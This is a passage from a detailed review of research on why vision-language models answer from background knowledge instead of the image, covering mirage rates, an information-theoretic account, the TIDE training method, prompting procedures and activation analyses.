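Here *Q* is the question, *V* is an image that goes with it, and *V′* is another image drawn independently for the same question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *G* is zero exactly when swapping images never changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

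Their experiments use a more practical version of the idea. They took 1,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, and showed each question with four different images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. A judge model, GPT-5.5, read each response along with a caption of the image the tested model had received. A response to a black or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image showed.

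On the 3,000 unsuitable inputs, the mirage rates of ten open-weight models ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images from the same domain and 24% of those from other domains. If it had ignored the images, the three rates should have been about the same, so it was clearly using them to some extent. But it still treated more than a third of the wrong images from the same domain as if they were the ones the questions were about.

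In one example, a model was asked which bright white structures formed an X. The image was real and of the right kind, but it did not show what the question asked about. The model answered that the structures in the image were "likely the vertebral bodies of the spine". Clues in the question's wording may explain how the model came up with this answer, but they cannot justify its claim that the structures were in this image.

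The rates are probably too high, because about 40% of the responses the judge flagged as mirages were not mirages according to human labels. The judge also flagged nearly all the responses that people did consider mirages. Two people labelled 420 responses, with a third settling disagreements, and the judge's agreement with them was moderate, at 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Results from Zhu and colleagues' edited image pairs support the same conclusion without relying on a judge to decide what counts as a mirage. A question's wording cannot give away the correct answers for both images in a pair, yet some models often gave the same answer for both.

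### What the training loss rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to how vision-language models learn. In ordinary training, a model receives an image *V*, a question *Q* and the correct answer *A*, and training adjusts its weights to minimize the average loss, where the loss on each example is −log *p*(*A* | *Q*, *V*). This loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

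The lowest average loss that any model can reach is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the image are both known. The lowest that a model can reach while ignoring the image is *H*(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is the price of ignoring the image:

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

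The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question already predicts the answer well, this quantity is small, so a model that ignores the image has almost the same loss as one that reads it.

Yes/no questions that the image settles completely make the size of the gap easy to work out. With the image, no uncertainty remains, so *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = 0 and the whole gap is *H*(*A* | *Q*). If the text predicts the correct answer with probability *p*, then

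$$I(A; V \mid Q) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

| How often the text predicts the answer | Extra loss from ignoring the image |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

In the circle example, suppose the question is whether AB is a diameter, and that it is one in 99% of the training figures that accompany such a question. A model that never reads the label and always gives "yes" a probability of 99% has an average loss only 0.08 bits per question higher than a perfect reader's. It is wrong about the remaining 1% of figures, which are the ones where checking the label matters.

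As long as the gap is above zero, the model with the lowest possible loss uses the image, so the calculation alone cannot explain why a trained model would fail to. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it receives any images. Its guesses from the question are therefore good from the start, leaving little error for the visual part to learn from. This hypothesis is plausible but is not part of the proof. *MIRAGE* proposes much the same cause. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers creates a similar weakness.

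The gap also differs greatly between subjects. Across the ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. These figures suggest that ignoring the image barely lowers accuracy in some fields and lowers it greatly in others, though they do not measure the mutual information itself.

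### Filling in the missing image

The second part of the theory applies even where images are essential. Training examples normally come with a suitable image, so the loss depends only on how the model handles suitable images, and nothing in training determines its response to a blank or mismatched one. A model could reach the lowest possible loss, read every suitable image perfectly and still invent an answer when the image is missing.

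Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as though it had imputed the image, meaning that it filled in the missing data with what is likely given the rest:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \sum_i w_i \, p(a \mid q, v_i)$$

The sum runs over the images *v*ᵢ that might have come with question *q*. Each weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that *v*ᵢ accompanies *q* in the training data, so the sum is a weighted average of the model's answers. Ahmed and colleagues then approximate this average by the model's answer for the most likely image.

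Suppose AB is a diameter in 70% of the figures that typically accompany the circle question, and the model reads figures perfectly. Without a figure, the model would write "AB is a diameter" about 70% of the time under the averaging formula, and every time under the approximation, which keeps only the most likely figure. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied over 200 runs of the same prompt, which fits the averaging formula better than the approximation.

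The imputation argument could also explain why invented medical images so often show disease. People tend to save and publish images that show something notable, so the likely image for a medical question is one with a finding. The match is suggestive, but the averaging is an assumption of the argument, and nobody derived it from how a network works. Researchers who probe models' internal activations are looking for more direct evidence.

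In this theory, the information gap explains errors made when the image is present but has too little influence, as when the model writes "AB is a diameter" despite a label of 160°, while imputation explains errors made when the image is absent. A training method could fix one kind of error without fixing the other.

One experiment supports the claim that ordinary training does nothing to discourage mirages. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on 3,000 questions, all with their correct images. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 56%, but its mirage rate on unsuitable images also rose, from 45% to 96%.

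Part of this increase may come from the form of the answers. Just telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%, and training on question-and-answer pairs may affect its style in a similar way. Similarly, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 attempted far more answers when told to give only a number.

### Training models to decline

If models invent images because their training data contains no unsuitable ones, an obvious remedy is to add some. Ahmed and colleagues do this with a two-stage method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence).

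The first stage is meant to make ignoring the image costly. It starts from the "evidence advantage" of an image *v* for an answer *a*, which is how much more likely the answer becomes when the model receives that image and not a blank one:

$$\mathcal{A}(v) = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, v)}{p(a \mid q, \text{blank})}$$

A contrastive loss then rewards the model when the correct image has a higher advantage than several incorrect ones:

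$$\text{contrastive loss} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\mathcal{A}(v_0)}}{e^{\mathcal{A}(v_0)} + e^{\mathcal{A}(v_1)} + \dots + e^{\mathcal{A}(v_{K-1})}}\right]$$

The correct image is *v*₀, and *K* is the total number of images compared. A model that ignores images gives all of them the same advantage, so the fraction is 1/*K* and the loss is log *K*, or 2.3 bits with five images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, if the image carries any information about the answer, no model that ignores images can minimise the ordinary loss and this one combined.

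In the second stage, the model sees each training question with four different images: the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. It is trained to give the usual answer for the correct image and to say that it cannot answer from this image for the other three. The 3,000 questions in the training set therefore gave 12,000 examples.

The researchers applied both stages to ten open-weight models and repeated the training with different random seeds for three of them, for 15 runs in all. Mirage rates fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark they did not use in training, the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged.

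The averages for the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the method works best and what it costs.

| Image shown with the question | Outcome measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question. To reject a wrong image from the same domain, it has to compare the image's details with the question, and nearly a quarter of these images still produced mirages. This case is the closest of the three to process hallucination, because the image looks like suitable evidence and the model can only discover that it is not by checking its content.

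The drawback is that the model also refuses some questions it could have answered. Across the four runs, false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. A run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of the questions that came with the correct image, and its accuracy dropped to 36% from the original model's 53%. The low end of the 2.9–18.1% range is therefore not a desirable result in practice.

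The balance between mirages and refusals can be adjusted after training. Making one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B slightly less likely to begin a refusal cut its false refusals on development questions from 29% to 10%, and its mirage rate after the change was 10%.

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets, using only the second stage.

| Training examples | Mirage rate | False refusals |
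|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Training on blank images taught the model to refuse blank images, but it still produced mirages for 92% of the wrong ones. General training in refusal did not help much either. The model had to see examples in which the question was reasonable and the image was the problem, as the imputation argument would predict. Wrong images picked at random from the training set worked about as well as ones carefully chosen to deceive.

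The first stage has much weaker support. When the researchers trained a model with the loss that their theorem covers, as a diagnostic, its mirage rate stayed near the original level. This is because the term for the blank image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the fraction and training never changes what the model does with a blank. The main experiments used a different contrast, which compares the network's internal representations of the question and the images, and the theorem does not apply to it. Training with this contrast alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%.

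The theorem correctly identifies which models minimise the loss, but it does not explain TIDE's success. The improvement comes from the second stage, which is based on the simpler observation that models had never been trained to decline to answer.

Some of the improvement does not require training the model. SigLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image matches a text, can screen out unsuitable images before the model answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this screening matched TIDE's mirage rate of 6.0% and produced slightly fewer false refusals (26% against 29%). The TIDE-trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45% against 38%). Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary lowered its mirage rate to 7%, but it refused 38% of valid questions. Larger models do better even without these measures. Within the same family, the mirage rate was 45% at 7 billion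 parameters and 28% at 72 billion.

This training did not make the model better at using an image that does belong to the question. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on what an image shows, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference within sampling error. In the circle problem, a model trained this way should notice that the figure is missing or that the attached image is a photograph of a dog. But if the figure is the right one and the label reads 160°, TIDE does not train the model to check the label before writing "AB is a diameter".

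## When the image contradicts expectation, do models fail to see it or fail to use it?

When a model writes "AB is a diameter" about a figure labelled 160°, it may have failed to read the label (a perceptual failure) or read the label but not used it (a process failure). A better vision encoder helps only with the perceptual failure.

To make the distinction precise, *Seeing is not Enough* uses *e*(*I*) for the evidence that a model extracts from an image *I*. In a perceptual failure, *e*(*I*) lacks the deciding detail. In a process failure, *e*(*I*) contains it, but the model's answer *Â* differs from the one that the proper process 𝒫 gives for the question *Q* and the decision *d*:

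$$\hat{A} \neq \mathcal{P}(e(I), Q, d)$$

The output does not show *e*(*I*), what the model extracted from the image, so researchers have to infer it. They vary the prompt, the question or the image and compare what the model writes.

### Several cars and one answer

The main experiment in *Seeing is not Enough* uses ambiguous questions, such as "What color is the car?" about a photograph that shows several cars of different colours. The researchers counted a response as correct if it listed the candidates or asked which one the user meant, and as over-answering if it gave only one answer. They wrote 457 of these questions about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and tested five models, three of them on only 100 of the questions.

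Each model answered under four conditions:

- **Default:** the question alone.
- **Listing:** an instruction to list every visible candidate before answering.
- **Markings:** visual annotations on the image, with no advice on how to decide.
- **Markings and procedure:** the same annotations, with an instruction to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, and then decide.

| Correct responses | Default | Listing | Markings | Markings and procedure |
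|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

By default, the models over-answered 95.8–100% of the time. Listing helped all five, but by very different amounts. For four of them, markings alone did little and the full procedure made a large difference. Gemini did as well with a simple list as with the full procedure, and better with the list on a second set of photographs (71% versus 61%).

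Models settled on one answer more than 95% of the time in the default condition, where the prompt did not ask them to list the candidates. The paper's abstract instead attributes this figure to models that correctly list the candidates. When the prompt did ask for a list, the rate ranged from 10% for Gemini to 85% for Mistral. It was about half or more for four of the models, but the paper does not report how many of their lists were complete.

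### Is naming one colour a mistake?

"What color is the car?" implies there is one car. Someone who asks it about a busy street probably has a particular car in mind, perhaps the nearest, so naming that car's colour is a reasonable reply. The researchers accepted only listing the cars' colours or asking which car was meant, and they report no human answers for comparison. If most people would also name one colour, the default results would be evidence that models follow a conversational convention, not of a process failure.

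Models received the same markings with and without the procedure, so its effect cannot come from a better view of the cars. The procedure also did not make the models avoid answering, since they gave a direct answer at least 99% of the time when only one object matched the question.

But the controls do not distinguish a failure to use evidence from a different interpretation of the question. The procedure's last step lets the model answer, list or ask, which implies that a single colour is not the only acceptable reply. The markings do not imply this. A useful further control would add only a sentence such as "If several objects match, mention them all", with no instruction to inspect or judge. If this raised the score to about 90%, the models had probably already seen the cars and interpreted the question as most people might.

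Over-answering is also not clearly a process hallucination, even if it is a process failure. A model that answers "red" may have taken the colour from a red car in the photograph and ignored the other cars, without filling in anything from background knowledge.

### Procedures that fit the decision

The researchers turned the procedure into a general prompt called SRT, for state, relevance and target. It instructs a model to extract the relevant state of the scene, check which relations matter, and give only an answer that the evidence supports. They tried it on 100 true-or-false statements about the positions of objects.

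| Accuracy on spatial statements | Default | Listing evidence | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 44% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73% | 71% | 70% |

With so few statements, each score is uncertain by up to about plus or minus ten points, and only Gemini's gain from SRT clearly exceeds this uncertainty. Nearly all of that gain came from listing the evidence, and the rest of the procedure added one point. On a larger set of 400 statements, SRT left Qwen's accuracy almost unchanged (78.5% before, 77.5% after).

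Procedures helped much more when they were tailored to the specific decision. The researchers collected photographs of activities such as assembly, traffic and crafts, and asked the models which stage each activity had reached. In one category, physical state transitions, the answer might depend on whether a tool has touched an object yet, or on whether the intended change is complete. The researchers wrote a version of SRT for each of these distinctions. The table gives average accuracy for three models on physical state transitions.

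| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 29.4% |
| General SRT | 46.1% |
| SRT for the wrong distinction | 26.7% |
| SRT for the distinction the model chose | 47.8% |
| SRT for the correct distinction, supplied by the researchers | 86.1% |

Across all five models, the correct version raised accuracy from 26.7% to 80.0%. The 80.0% is an upper limit, because the researchers used their own labels to pick the version that fitted each photograph. When the three models chose for themselves, they identified the right distinction in only 35–62% of these photographs, and the result was hardly better than with general SRT.

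Supplying the correct distinction also gives away part of the answer, because it narrows the possible stages to two. As a control, the researchers gave the five models the distinction and the two candidate stages, but no procedure. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 55.7%, and adding the matching procedure raised it to 76.7%.

Some of that further gain may come from formatting. The procedure included an answer template, which the control lacked, and 87% of the answers written with the procedure were readable, compared with 66% of the control answers. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and by that measure the procedure added 21 to 28 percentage points in each of the four main activity categories. When they excluded unreadable answers, its effect ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17, depending on the model.

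Even a matching procedure can lower accuracy. For photographs of drawing and crafts, accuracy fell from 79.2% with the two candidate stages alone to 42.9% when the matching procedure was added. The researchers suggest that when simpler information is almost enough to answer a question, further instructions mainly create opportunities for error.

These results do not cleanly separate a failure to see the image from a failure to use it. An instruction to check whether the tool touches the object tells a model both how to decide and where to look. If the model then notices a detail it would otherwise have missed, the instruction has corrected a failure to see.

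### Ruling out the expected answer

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a missing word in a caption to find where the expected answer overrides what the image shows. In their main example, the image shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption is "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", and a model may write "volleyball" because the caption's wording makes that word likely.

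They divided the task into four stages for analysis and tested the first three with yes/no questions. They do not claim that models go through the stages in this order.

| Stage | Question or task | Correct answer | Average gap between unbiased and biased cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 9.8 points |
| 2. Identify the relationships | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes | 10.7 points |
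| 3. Rule out the alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No | 33.7 points |
| 4. Decide | Complete the caption | Soccer | Defines the two groups |

The gaps compare two groups of captions that the model had completed incorrectly without the image. Once it received the image, the model kept its wrong word in biased cases and used the image to correct it in unbiased cases. The averages cover four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

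The models scored lowest at stage 3 in both biased and unbiased cases. In biased cases, they scored 64–93% at stage 1, 74–89% at stage 2 and 16–30% at stage 3. In unbiased cases, they scored 53–61% at stage 3.

One reason is that, to answer "no" at stage 3, a model has to connect each sport with the right people. It can answer "yes" at the first two stages without doing this, because women, men, soccer and volleyball are all in the picture. A model that answers "yes" to both "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the women playing volleyball?" has some evidence for the correct answer, but has not used it to rule out the expected one. The equivalent in the circle example would be accepting both that angle AOB is 160° and that AB is a diameter.

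The size of the stage 3 gap also partly follows from how the groups were formed. A model enters the biased group by writing "volleyball", and the stage 3 question is whether the women are playing volleyball, so a model that answers consistently fails. A tendency to answer "yes" would also raise scores at stages 1 and 2, leaving less room for a gap there, and lower scores at stage 3. The 33.7-point gap therefore shows that wrong completions usually went along with a wrong answer about the scene, but not that a failure to rule out the alternative caused the wrong completions.

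Fang and colleagues also examined cases in which a model answered all the questions in the first three stages correctly. In these cases, five models, including one with 12 billion parameters, completed about 90–98% of the captions correctly. If models often failed to use evidence they had, many of these captions should have been wrong.

Accuracy in these cases was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the wording favoured the wrong word very strongly. The strength of this preference is

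$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w})}{P(\hat{w}) + P(w_{\text{gold}})}$$

where *ŵ* is the word the model chooses without the image, *w*<sub>gold</sub> is the correct word, and both probabilities are also calculated without the image. The comparison was between captions with a score of at least 0.99 and the rest.

Process failures therefore seem much rarer here than in the car experiment. A likely reason is that the soccer caption has one clearly correct answer, while the right response to "What color is the car?" is debatable.

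Process failures still occur, and rewording a caption can remove some of them. One model completed "A lone red, ___, and black race car" with "Porsche". When the caption instead described the car as "red, ___, and black", the model correctly wrote "white". The image and the visual facts in the caption were the same both times. Fang and colleagues made 100 such pairs for each of the five models, but they selected them to show that the effect can occur, so the pairs don't show how often it does. They add that rewording changes more than the strength of the prior, so the prior may not be the only cause.

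### Editing the cues behind an answer

In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) changed the image and kept the question the same. They used strong models to write reasoning traces with each visual cue marked. A model then proposed a small edit to a cue that would make a different answer option correct, and an image generator made the edit. After human checks, they had more than 640 image pairs.

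One question is "Why does the front of the train appear dirty?" In the original photograph, the answer is that nobody has washed the train for some time. The edit adds water streaks to the train and damp patches to the gravel, which is meant to change the answer to a rainstorm. This example is not entirely convincing, because a train with water streaks may also have gone unwashed.

All 17 models became less accurate after the edits, by between 0.8 and 17.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, fell from 89.0% to 82.8%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores say little about current ones, but the pattern of errors is still informative. The researchers measured it with a repeat ratio:

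$$\text{repeat ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs answered correctly before the edit and identically after it}}{\text{pairs answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it}}$$

The ratio ranged from 69% to 88%. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would repeat its old answer only a third of the time.

In VFaith, Yu and colleagues interpret repeated answers as a sign that models rely on memory, but a model that never noticed the water streaks would also repeat its answer. A separate test suggests that models often missed such details. For each of 91 edited images, the models had to select every true statement from four about visual details. They got 16–51% of these questions fully right, compared with about 6% for random selection, so they were detecting some of the details. If their errors on the four statements were independent, they judged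 about 64–84% of individual statements correctly.

Many of the repeated answers may therefore come from perceptual failures. To find out how many, the researchers would have to test perception and reasoning on the same edits and match the results pair by pair. The cues came from reference traces, so a tested model may have relied on different details of the image.

### Harder questions about the same image

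Singla and colleagues, whose missing-image control showed that their questions needed the images, also studied how accuracy changes when the image stays the same and the question changes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images that already had one. Three drew on the original question or on smaller questions about details in the image, and the fourth was based on the image alone. Eleven models answered with the images present, and a language model judged their answers.

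The resulting percentages are accuracy scores, which do not directly measure how much a model relied on its priors, although the paper's title refers to measuring this. Every model did worse on the image-only questions than on the originals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

Singla and colleagues take the drop as a first sign that models lose helpful hints when a question contains less of the original text. Their missing-image control suggests this effect is small. Without images, Phi-4 correctly answered 5.2% of the original questions and 3.0% of the image-only questions. Hints that work without the image can therefore explain only about 2 of the 40 percentage points Phi-4 lost. Wording could still help a model that has a partial view of the image, but this control would not detect that.

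Difficulty is a simpler explanation. Gemini was prompted to write "extremely challenging" questions, and Claude rated the image-only questions 4.1 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 2.5 for the originals. The image-only questions also asked about different things, averaging 1.3 for similarity to the originals on a scale from 1 (entirely different) to 5 (nearly identical). Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied, so Gemini often got its own questions wrong.

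In another experiment, Singla and colleagues added solved questions about the same image to the prompt. When a question was built from smaller ones, adding the smaller questions and their answers raised accuracy by about 18 points on average. They conclude that the models had failed to put the visual evidence together. But the added answers also supplied visual evidence. If a question depends on the heights of several bars in a chart and the prompt gives those heights, the model no longer has to read the chart. The improvement therefore fits a perceptual failure at least as well as a process failure.

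### Worked examples as a test of unused ability

Solved questions about other images avoid this problem because they reveal nothing about the image being tested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to separate abilities a model lacks from abilities it has but does not use. When asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, models often answer "2". The researchers added examples to the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". If the model then answers "3", it could already count the legs, and the examples only prompted it to do so.

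They describe this as a choice between strategies, such as counting the legs or recalling how many the animal normally has. The probability of an answer *A* is a weighted average over the strategies *s*:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid I, Q, s)\, p(s \mid I, Q, D)$$

Here *D* is the set of worked examples. The examples change the weights, which are the probabilities that the model uses each strategy, but they do not make any strategy more accurate.

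To illustrate this prediction with invented numbers, suppose the examples make the model count the legs 70% of the time instead of 40%, and that it otherwise recalls that peacocks have two legs.

| How often counting gives the right number | Accuracy on a three-legged peacock | Accuracy on a two-legged peacock |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% → 63% | 96% → 93% |
| 30% | 12% → 21% | 72% → 51% |

If the model counts well, examples help a lot with unusual animals and do little harm with normal ones. If it counts badly, they help less and do more harm, because the model stops relying on a prior that was usually right.

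Wang and colleagues tested this with 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones in which the expected answer was wrong. The five tasks were counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Two people who did not know the intended answers had to agree on every image. The table shows by how many percentage points 16 worked examples changed the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models.

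| Model | Images | All five tasks | Counting legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Altered | +15.1 | +32.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | Ordinary | −1.6 | −7.0 |
| 235 billion parameters | Altered | +27.2 | +29.4 |
| 235 billion parameters | Ordinary | +2.9 | −6.3 |

The improvement was mostly on altered images, so the examples did more than teach the answer format. In leg counting, accuracy on normal animals also fell, as predicted. Models with roughly 30 billion parameters from Qwen3-VL and four other model families gained 9.7 to 30.3 points on ordinary and altered images combined.

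Learning to expect unusual answers, as the models might have done from the many altered images in the examples, would not be enough to count legs correctly. A model that only avoided "2" for the peacock would still have to choose among 1, 3, 4 and 5. In a test without examples, hiding the parts of the image that encoded the animal's identity raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at counting legs by 14 points. This also suggests that the model had an ability that its prior was suppressing.

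The direction task is weaker evidence. The correct answer was always front, back, left or right for ordinary images, and always up or down for altered ones. The worked examples included all six answers, so they may have helped partly by making models more likely to answer "up" or "down".

Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained much less, but they may have had visual abilities that this method could not bring out. Shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference, which suggests that they barely used the examples. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in the main tests, so the results cover only final answers and do not show which steps a model would have checked in its reasoning.

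The evidence for a missing ability is stronger for the larger models. Worked examples helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. The researchers then asked the models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes in an image, with no familiar animal to suggest a wrong answer. Examples still did not reliably help, and accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15. If a model cannot count ten shapes, prompting it to rely on the image will not fix that.

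## Where inside the model does background knowledge win over the image?

A model's output shows which answer it gave, but not how close the other answer came or which parts of the network determined the result. With open-weight models, researchers can investigate both by recording activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output), changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes.

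Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, did this with eleven open-weight models of eight designs. In their main example, a picture shows a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. The model has to complete a short statement about what is on the shoulder, and background knowledge suggests a parrot.

Most of the results come from a set of 500 such pictures. A picture counted as a conflict for a model only if the model gave the expected answer without the image, which left 391 to 425 conflicts per model. When shown the image, the models gave the answer it supported in 64–82% of conflicts and followed background knowledge in the other 18–36%.

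### The margin between two answers

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Vankadaru and DuTell subtract the logit of the expected answer from that of the answer the image supports:

$$m = z_{\text{eagle}} - z_{\text{parrot}}$$

They measure this margin at the answer position, just before the model writes its answer, and use only the first token of each answer. If *m* is positive, "eagle" is more likely than "parrot". A margin of 1 makes "eagle" about 2.7 times as likely, because a difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The margin can also change while the answer stays the same. If an edit to the picture lowers *m* from 4 to 1, the model still answers "eagle", but "eagle" is less likely relative to "parrot" than it was before.

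### Clarity and the strength of the prior

To find out what tips the balance, the researchers blurred the pictures or added noise in steps, and fitted this formula to the outcomes:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{image wins}) = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

- The left side is the log-odds that the image wins, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)).
- τ is the clarity of the picture. It is 1 for an untouched picture and 1/(1 + σ²) after a blur of radius σ pixels.
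- π is the strength of the prior, measured as the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model has no image, minus the median of that margin.
- *a* and *b* are the weights of the two cues, and *c* is the log-odds for a clear picture with a median prior.

The fit also has a separate term for noise, which does not affect the example below.

For LLaVA-NeXT, a model with 7 billion parameters, one published fit gives *a* = 0.127, *b* = 0.163 and *c* = 1.24. The median prior is 4.74, so without the image the expected answer is typically about 114 times as likely as the other one. Suppose the pirate picture has a blur of radius 8 and a prior 3 units above the median. Then log τ = log(1/65) = −4.17, and the log-odds are

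$$0.127 \times (-4.17) - 0.163 \times 3 + 1.24 = 0.22$$

which corresponds to a probability of 55% that the model answers "eagle".

| Chance that the image wins | Median prior | Prior 3 units stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 78% | 68% |
| Blur of radius 8 | 67% | 55% |

Both effects are modest. A prior 3 units stronger makes the expected answer 20 times as likely in advance, but the image loses only about 10 percentage points. The weights are approximate, since another fit for the same model gives 0.11 and 0.19.

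Both weights were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models, but the weight of the prior was too uncertain to tell on Gemma-3. The two effects add up in log-odds, so a clearer picture helps whether the prior is weak or strong. Together they explain only 3–10% of the variation in outcomes (measured as deviance on held-out pictures). Given one picture where the model followed the image and one where it followed the prior, the formula would rank them correctly 60–71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it can't reliably predict which pictures a model will get wrong.

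Whether the image wins over background knowledge depends on how clear the image is after the model resizes it. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 pixels. The strongest blur, applied to the full-size picture, lowered the image's win rate only from 73% to 68%, because shrinking removed most of the blur. The same blur applied after shrinking lowered the rate to 36%. An angle label that is sharp in the original figure may therefore be unclear in the version the network receives.

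The researchers also tested whether the priors come from ordinary text. In a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, they counted how often the last few words of each statement were followed by the expected answer and how often by the answer shown in the image. The ratio of these counts correlated with the strength of the prior at 0.50–0.54 in five models. For a separate set of pictures of objects in unusual colours, the correlation was only 0.12–0.17 after they controlled for how common each answer is. Word frequency therefore partly explains some priors but explains little about others.

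### Frontier models

Companies do not release the activations of their leading models, so the researchers could test three of these models only by their behaviour. They set each model to low reasoning and asked it to complete the statement with one fitting word.

| Image wins | Clear picture | Strongest blur | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 88% |
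| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 92% |

These three models followed the image more often than the open models did, but the comparison is loose. When the pictures were clear, 10–12% of the three models' replies matched neither answer, and the researchers dropped them, whereas the open models only had to rank the two answers. Image clarity reliably affected all three models, but the prior reliably affected only GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers took the prior's strength from the open models' margins because the companies' interfaces do not supply comparable figures.

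### The object that contradicts the prior

The researchers tested whether the outcome depends on the contradicting object, such as the eagle, or on the whole picture. They outlined the object, which typically covers 10–11% of the pixels, and converted it to grayscale, blurred it or added noise. They then made the same edits to everything except the object.

On ten of the eleven models, all three edits (blur, noise and grayscale) lowered the margin more when applied to the object than to the rest of the picture. On Gemma-3, only blur and noise did. Turning an area of the same size elsewhere gray changed the margin by at most 0.13 logits, so the amount of picture edited does not explain the effect.

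When a picture is blurred, restoring only the object also makes models follow the image more often. With the strongest blur over the whole picture, LLaVA-1.5 followed the image in 38% of cases. Restoring the object raised this to 73%, close to the 78% for the clear picture, while restoring an equal area elsewhere added about 6 points. Across nine models, restoring the object added 10–35 points.

But when the picture was already clear, making the object easier to see did not help. Sharpening the object or increasing its contrast did not raise the image's win rate on any of nine models, although the researchers had predicted it would. Cropping the picture to the object lowered the rate on eight of them. The crop corrected 13–29% of the cases the prior had won, but it also introduced errors in 7–19% of the cases the image had won, and there were more of those cases.

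### Tracing the evidence through the layers

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector of activations at every token's position. The image can affect the answer only if information moves from the positions of the visual tokens to the position where the model produces the answer.

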